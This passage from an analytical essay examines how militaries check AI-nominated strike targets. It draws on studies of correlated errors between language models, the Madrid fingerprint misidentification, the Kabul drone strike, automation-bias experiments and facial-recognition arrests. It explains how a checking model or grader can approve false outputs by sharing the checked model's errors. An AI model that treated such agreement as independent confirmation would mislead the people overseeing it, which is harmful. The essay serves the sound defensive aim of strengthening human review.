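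The account doesn't name an official who confirmed the changes or give an example of a target that the new checks stopped. It does report that Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building and an analyst drops the target, the wrong entry stays in place until the responsible agency amends it, and another user may find it in the meantime. This limit makes sense because software that could rewrite the database would turn its own mistakes into official entries, which other programs would then treat as confirmation.

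The checks will probably remain in use after the war. Harper reports that in March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year.

### Three kinds of check

"Reassessing" the intelligence on the hypothetical house could mean any of these:

| Check | Result for the house | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
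| Run the same model again on the same data | The phone records produce a score of 0.87 again | A glitch in one run |
| Run a different model on the same data | Another model gives the phone records 0.81 | Flaws peculiar to the first model |
| Look for new data | A search finds an advertisement that lists the phone's number as a shop's | Misleading phone records |

A second algorithm cannot add a source without new data, because only new data can add an origin. A defender of algorithmic checks could answer that origins matter only because they affect errors. If two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would catch most of the first one's, and an army might reasonably give the second model's agreement some weight. Researchers can measure whether the models' mistakes are related.

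### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to protect critical systems by having people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

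Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Different programmers made similar mistakes in the harder parts of the problem.

A second version was still a very good check on the first. The average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one, so a designer who assumed independence would have understated the risk of a joint failure more than thirtyfold. The experiment covered only programming mistakes. Misleading radar data could have made all 27 versions wrong together.

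### Shared errors in AI models

Running the same AI model again catches few of its errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small language models make rough estimates of quantities and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. On one data set, the correlation was 0.91 between errors in two answers from the same model and 0.59 between errors in answers from different models.

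Models that read images also often repeat their errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six of them three times each on the same path-following puzzles, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and random errors would rarely match like this.

Switching to a different model helps more, but models from different companies still often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and about 13% if they had picked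 at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An army that bought a nominating model from one company and a checking model from another could end up with two nearly identical models.

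The study also used some models' answers to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. A model that checks nominations could similarly approve false ones by sharing the nominating model's mistakes.

Whether commanders meet in a house is a yes-or-no question, so two models that are both wrong about it give the same answer. The value of a second model as a check therefore depends on how often both are wrong about the same house. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights, but the experiment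 doesn't show why the correlations differ.

To see what such correlations would mean for nominations, suppose two models each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary houses. If r is the correlation of their errors on those houses, the chance that the second repeats a false flag from the first is 0.05 + 0.95 × r. The last column uses the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them false. The second model is now the only check, and it still confirms 90% of the true nominations.

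| Correlation of errors | Chance of repeating a false flag | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.07 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.42 | 45% | 5.3% |

At 0.42, the second model is still useful because it removes more than half of the false nominations. But staff who treated it as an independent source would think their approvals were about nine times as safe as they really were. A weaker model that was built differently might also be a better check on a leading model than a rival leading model would be, as long as it was accurate enough.

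The correlation between two models varies widely from task to task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.77 when it included GPT-4o. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the high figure may come from real surprises, which any sensible forecaster would get wrong. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true value for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36, still well below 0.74.

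An army therefore can't apply a figure from a public test to its own software. It would have to compare the two models' past errors, as it would for any two sources.

### More models, same blind spots

Adding more models doesn't remove the cases that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Measuring only pairs would therefore underestimate the risk that a whole panel is wrong.

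A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers often won the vote because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

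Similar problems appear in image recognition, which matters more for finding military objects. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten differently designed models on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light for each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all of them in two classes. The paper traces the confusion to the recorded light, not the pixels' locations. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested several models on images of skin. Every model misclassified the same 823 images, while chance would have produced about three such images at most. The paper attributes these shared errors partly to ambiguity in the images, which also misleads dermatologists.

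If a satellite picture doesn't show what distinguishes a barracks from a school, running another model on it is unlikely to help, and having a person look at the same picture may not help either. Someone who has been inside the building could tell at once which it is.

Some researchers adjust the correlations between models for the difficulty of each question, to learn whether the models resemble each other in ways that difficulty doesn't explain. An officer deciding on a strike has no reason to make this adjustment. If two models both mistake a school for a barracks because the picture is hard to read, the second has failed as a check, however different its design.

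### What algorithmic checks do well

The checks are still useful, because old records are a common problem and software is well suited to finding them. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report. Few people can check such data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to do it.

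At an hour per target, checking the 13,000 targets of the campaign against Iran would have taken about 43 analysts working eight hours a day for 38 days. That is manageable, but the 1,000 targets of the first day alone would have needed 125 analysts. A human review also starts to go out of date as soon as it ends, whereas software could compare every entry with new pictures and public maps each night. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review.

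Running such checks on everything would also fix a weakness in the older procedure. Computer vision could already compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. But military experts told Albergotti that this step followed when a human reviewer noticed something odd, so a reviewer who noticed nothing wouldn't have asked for it.

A check can be a good reason to stop even if it isn't independent. Suppose such a check flags 60% of false nominations and 5% of true ones. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations are false, it flags 60 false ones and 45 true ones. A person who reviews those 105 files will be looking where mistakes are most common.

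The lack of a flag is much weaker evidence. Of the 895 nominations that pass, 40 (4.5%) are false. Passing has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, compared with 18 for the independent source in the earlier example. If the checking model shares errors with the nominating model, it will flag fewer false nominations, and passing will be even weaker evidence. Staff should therefore treat a flag as grounds for holding a nomination, but not its absence as corroboration.

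### When data found by software could count

Software that searches for new data may find a real second source. Palantir demonstrated such a tool in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The tool searches for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians gather within a user-chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the No Strike List, a worldwide American list of certain civilian facilities. The user chooses any other data sets and how often to repeat the search.

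The search's value depends largely on which data sets it covers. The No Strike List can be out of date, so finding no match may mean only that nobody has added the building, as in Belgrade in 1999. Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs from social media and material from aid groups. Much of this is in videos and documents that AI tools can search but staff have no time to go through by hand. An aid worker's recent photograph of children at the building's gate would be new information from a new source, even though software found it.

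Before such a find can count in favour of an attack, staff have to trace its origin, as they would for any other report. A label on an online map might come from the same old report as the military's entry, and one map service might have copied it from another. The find must also be separate from the software's inputs and bear on whether commanders meet in the house.

A person should then examine the original item. If a model labels a video "armed men entering", staff have only that model's interpretation, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that nominated the house. An analyst who watches the video might see that the men are carrying pipes. The analyst also needs to check when and where the video was filmed and whether it is genuine, since anyone with a grudge can post a false story or a fabricated picture.

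A large search, like a week of drone surveillance of one house, is likely to turn up something suspicious. If each of 200 posts about an ordinary house has an independent 1% chance of seeming to show a link to the armed group, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Staff can allow for this only if the software records what it searched and reports everything relevant, including evidence against the nomination. It would also help if staff wrote down in advance what they were looking for.

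Suppose the search finds a video that a resident posted last week, showing a known commander entering the house. An analyst watches it, matches the doorway to a drone photograph, confirms the date and establishes that the nominating software never used it. The resident could then count as a second source for that visit, and the search program would only be the means of finding her. If Maven gives the analyst only a one-line summary that open sources indicate meetings at the house, the analyst does not yet have a second source.

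These conditions apply to material that supports an attack. Staff should be less strict about material that weighs against one. If an online map of unknown origin labels a target as a school, they should hold the strike until someone has found out whether it is one.

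## How knowing the machine's answer affects the search for corroboration

An analyst who has read the nomination before watching the resident's video expects to see a commander. If the man in the doorway is hard to make out, the analyst may identify him as the commander because of that expectation. The video would still have a different origin from the phone records, so tracing it would reveal no problem. But the two sources would no longer be independent, because the analyst would be more likely to repeat a mistake made by the software. Police forces and forensic laboratories have published more about this problem than armies have.

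### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a picture of it through Interpol. An FBI examiner marked seven features of the print and had a computer search for them in databases holding the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates. The examiner decided that the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print, and did not compare the rest of that list. A second examiner verified the match, a unit chief agreed, and in May the FBI arrested Mayfield. A court-appointed expert also said the print was his. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

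The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the mistake and published its findings in 2006. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the computer could return only other people's prints, and the database covered so many people that the closest one was very similar to his. As many as ten features of the print on the bag lined up with features on both men's fingers. A search of this kind tends to find the innocent person most likely to confuse an examiner. One fingerprint expert told the investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search.

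Software that searches a whole town for meeting places creates the same difficulty. The ordinary houses it wrongly flags are the ones that look most like meeting places, so they will often look suspicious to the analyst too.

The examiner also changed his reading of the evidence to fit the candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, he revised the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked on the print from the bag. Four of those five had been right the first time. He then found five more features that Daoud's finger does not have, which raised the number of matching points from 10 to 15. The FBI required a supervisor's written approval for any match with fewer than 12 points, so the five nonexistent features put the match above that threshold. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that a fixed minimum number of points would not necessarily have prevented the error.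 An officer who needs a second source could make a similar mistake with a blurred photograph.

It is less clear whether knowing the first examiner's answer misled the people who checked it. The unit chief admitted that his respect for his colleagues had biased his review. The official verifier declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, and investigators did not find enough evidence that the procedure had biased him. They gave weight to the fact that the court's expert made the same mistake despite having no FBI colleagues to please. This counts against social pressure as the explanation but does not rule out expectation, because the expert also knew the FBI's answer before he looked. Knowing the answer does not always lead to agreement, since the Spanish laboratory compared Mayfield's prints after the FBI had named him and reported in April that they did not match.

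FBI examiners said that a verifier rarely refused to confirm an identification. The unit chief had not had to settle such a dispute since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may have seldom challenged them. An army could learn about its own reviews by recording how often the second analyst disagrees with the first, and which of the two turns out to be right.

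Meanwhile, FBI agents watching Mayfield around the clock found nothing that linked him to the bombings. They did learn that he was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case and had contacts with suspected terrorists. The laboratory did not know this when it made the match, but it did by the time the Spanish laboratory disagreed. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that these facts probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider the match. The unit chief said the examiners might have been more sceptical about someone with an ordinary background. The facts about Mayfield were true and came from sources separate from the fingerprint, but they were very weak evidence that he had touched a bag in Madrid.

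### Eight hours of video in Kabul

The August 2021 drone strike on an aid worker's car in Kabul shows that hours of new observation can add almost no corroboration. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The military had intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drone crews followed one for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, gave colleagues lifts, ran errands and filled containers with water to take home. Military observers interpreted this as preparation for a bombing.

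Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official review, including 22 who took part directly in the strike. The Defense Department's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of his classified findings, attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Said found no violation of the law of war. According to the defence publication Janes, he told reporters that he had no reason to question the original intelligence and that the error probably lay in connecting it to one particular house and car.

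The video was a poor check on that connection. If the driver's stops were as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, each had a likelihood ratio of 1, and all eight together should have left the odds unchanged. But if observers treated each stop as slightly suspicious and gave it a ratio of 1.5, the eight stops would multiply the odds by about 26. Observers who initially saw a 20% chance that the driver was a bomber would then put it at 86%.

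The observers also missed evidence against the strike. CBS News reported that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time. Confirmation bias may be only part of the reason. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that the strike team had to review in hours. He also knew what he was looking for. The public summary does not separate the effects of bias, haste and poor communication.

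Said called the strike very unusual and advised against drawing conclusions about other strikes from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* responds that the case raises questions about the whole programme's methods. The time pressure was exceptional, but crews routinely watch people they already suspect. No public evidence suggests that software nominated the car. A human tip seems to have been enough to produce the error, and a machine nomination could do the same.

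### Experiments on repeated sources

The observers in Kabul read too much into new evidence. People can also count old evidence twice, even when they can see where it came from. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran four experiments in which volunteers read news articles that disagreed about a forecast, such as whether Japan's economy would grow. The articles on the majority side cited different primary sources for some readers and the same one for others, but both groups were equally confident in the majority's conclusion. This happened even when participants had just said that agreement among separate sources was more believable.

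Later work suggests that the problem is partly uncertainty about whether the sources are independent. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes replicated the finding when the independence of the primary sources was unclear. When the materials emphasised that the sources were independent, participants distinguished better between several sources and one repeated source. This supports putting the results of source tracing on the first page of a target file, since an analyst may not work them out from the citations.

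Merged reports are even harder to assess. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid people to estimate a number from four clues. One group saw the first clue and three averages, each of which combined the first clue with one of the others. Some participants used simple arithmetic to recover all four clues, but many just averaged the four numbers on the screen, which gave the first clue 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. An analyst reading summaries that all draw on the same phone records faces a similar problem, usually without knowing how the summaries were put together.

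The participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. Trained analysts may do better, though the earlier experiments on grading reports are not encouraging.

### Experiments on following an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries deferred to advice when identifying military aircraft. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

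People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A one-hour introduction to targeting software might therefore make an army's analysts trust it more without making them better at judging its output.

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful looking was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets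 had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, according to the paper's statistical model.

Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. They had also done better than the public in practice rounds, answering 77% correctly against 52%, but the gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment doesn't show that West Point's training caused the gap, partly because the public took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used chatbots.

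Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates the groups' distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 easier rounds with advice. The paper counts 516 trials, so it can have excluded very few in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected its advice.

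For targeting, the most important feature of this design is that everyone answered before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who receives a nomination sees the machine's answer first. An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), came closer to the analyst's situation by giving 27 radiologists breast scans along with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Reading scans is a different task from recognising aircraft, so seeing the advice first may explain only part of the difference between the radiologists and the cadets.

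Distrust of software can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Precautions against relying on a nomination should not stop analysts from seeing the software's evidence against an attack.

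### Police rules for facial recognition

Many American police departments have a similar rule for facial recognition. Officers may treat a match as a lead, but they need independent evidence before they arrest anyone.

In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. A detective then put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been present at the theft and had only watched the same video, so her identification was not independent corroboration of the match, though it seemed to be.

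Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted detailed restrictions:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match plus a line-up that directly follows from it.
- They may not hold such a line-up at all unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
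- It must audit the cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These terms are more precise than the military rules and bills on machine nominations because they identify a kind of apparent corroboration that does not count.

A photo line-up built around a facial recognition match is unreliable even when the witness saw the culprit. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition software had suggested her, and the victim, who had met the robbers, then chose her photograph. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Although the victim was a separate source from the security camera, the software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the video, and the same resemblance could mislead the victim. Nobody had described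 a visibly pregnant robber, which should have counted heavily against the match.

A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose a witness picks out the real culprit 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his appearance, the witness might pick him 5% of the time, so the identification has a likelihood ratio of 12. If software chose him from millions of photographs because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. Starting from that rough estimate, an identification with a ratio of 12 would raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 4% to 33%, while one with a ratio of 1.5 would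 raise it only to 6%.

Intelligence staff can make the same mistake with informants. If they show the tea server a photograph of the nominated house and ask whether the commanders met there, she may say yes because it looks like the right sort of house, or because she can tell what they want to hear. It would be better to show her photographs of that house and several similar ones from the same block, and to use a questioner who doesn't know which one the software flagged.

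Police often ignore their own rules requiring them to corroborate a facial recognition match. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on 23 departments that had detailed records of their use of the software. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. The count covers departments, not arrests, and few departments keep such records, so it doesn't give a national rate.

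The comparison with war has limits. A facial recognition match is a claim about who is in a picture, while the nomination of a house is a claim about what people use it for and whether they still do. Police can question a suspect, check an alibi or test for DNA, but an army may have no way into the town to investigate. Soldiers also face an enemy who may be about to attack, so delay can get people killed, which seldom happens in a shoplifting case. On the other hand, Williams and Mayfield were alive to protest and had lawyers to help them. The people in a wrongly nominated house usually learn of the mistake too late to correct it, and the army may never learn of it. An army therefore has more reason than a police department to insist on independent evidence.

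### Reviewing evidence blind

The usual remedy in forensic science is blind review, in which the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. There is fair evidence that this knowledge matters. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, and falsely said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original answer. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but misleading information clearly can change an expert's judgment.

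In a larger study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners made six false identifications, and no two examiners made the same one, so a second examiner who didn't know the first answer would probably have caught all six. The examiners also missed about 7.5% of true matches, and a second reading would have caught most of those. The study had no comparison group that knew the first answer, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from blindness.

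After the Mayfield case, the FBI began requiring examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's. If they notice something new during the comparison, they must mark it on a second photograph, so that the original record stays unchanged. Reviewers also proposed sending verifiers some packages with decoy prints, to stop them from assuming that a colleague had found a match. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that the laboratory tried this, but that realistic decoys were difficult and slow to make.

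The FBI settled on a method that takes fewer resources. A blind verifier checks cases in which examiners reached a conclusion about only one print, because these carry the greatest risk of a false match. The cases include prints that the first examiner had excluded or found inconclusive, so the verifier cannot infer from receiving a print that the first examiner found a match. A supervisor chooses the verifier from another team and supplies unmarked photographs. Examiners told the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the first result. That is good evidence that the blinding worked, though the Inspector General's review does not report how many errors the blind checks caught.

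A targeting staff could adapt this method to the nominated house:

1. A coordinator from outside the nominating team collects the raw material on the house and on several similar houses, and removes all scores and flags.
2. A second analyst records what people seem to use each house for, how strong the evidence is and what contradicts it.
3. The coordinator then reveals the nomination. The analyst may revise the judgment, but the first version stays in the file.

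The decoys have to be convincing. If a drone has watched only the house that the software flagged, the analyst will recognise the nomination by the amount of video. Staff would need to get similar coverage of the other houses or cut all the material to the same length. Ideally, some decoys would be houses that the software scored highly and soldiers later found to be ordinary. The analyst's answers on those would show how often reviewers confirm false nominations, which is one of the numbers that armies lack.

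When there is no time to prepare decoys, the analyst can at least examine the material and write down a judgment before seeing the score, as the cadets did. This is weaker than a review with decoys because an analyst who receives only flagged houses knows that each one is already under suspicion.

An analyst who isn't shown the nomination may not know that the file concerns commanders, and so may overlook a face or nickname that matters. Revealing information in stages reduces this problem, because the analyst can go back to the material after recording a first judgment.

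Blind review is also no substitute for a second source. It only prevents the software's answer from influencing how the analyst reads that source.

No army seems to have published how much work it takes to review nominations this way. The earlier estimate for the campaign against Iran was 43 analysts at an hour per target. Adding one decoy for every three real files would raise that to 57 analysts, and adding one for every real file would raise it to 85, not counting the coordinators who prepare the material. Reviews as short as the 20 seconds reported in Gaza would leave no time for this. An army short of analysts could follow the FBI and reserve blind review for the riskiest cases, such as people and ordinary buildings that software has nominated from indirect signs.

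For urgent strikes, Said suggested placing someone with the strike team to challenge its conclusions, a role often called a red team. That person could ask useful questions, but would usually have heard the team's theory first. A blind check might also fit into a few hours. In Kabul, someone could have shown part of the video to an analyst who knew nothing of the warning about a white Corolla, and asked what the driver seemed to be doing. If the analyst had described a man running errands, the strike team would have learned that its suspicion came from the warning and not from the video. That description would not have proved the driver harmless, since a bomber might look the same.
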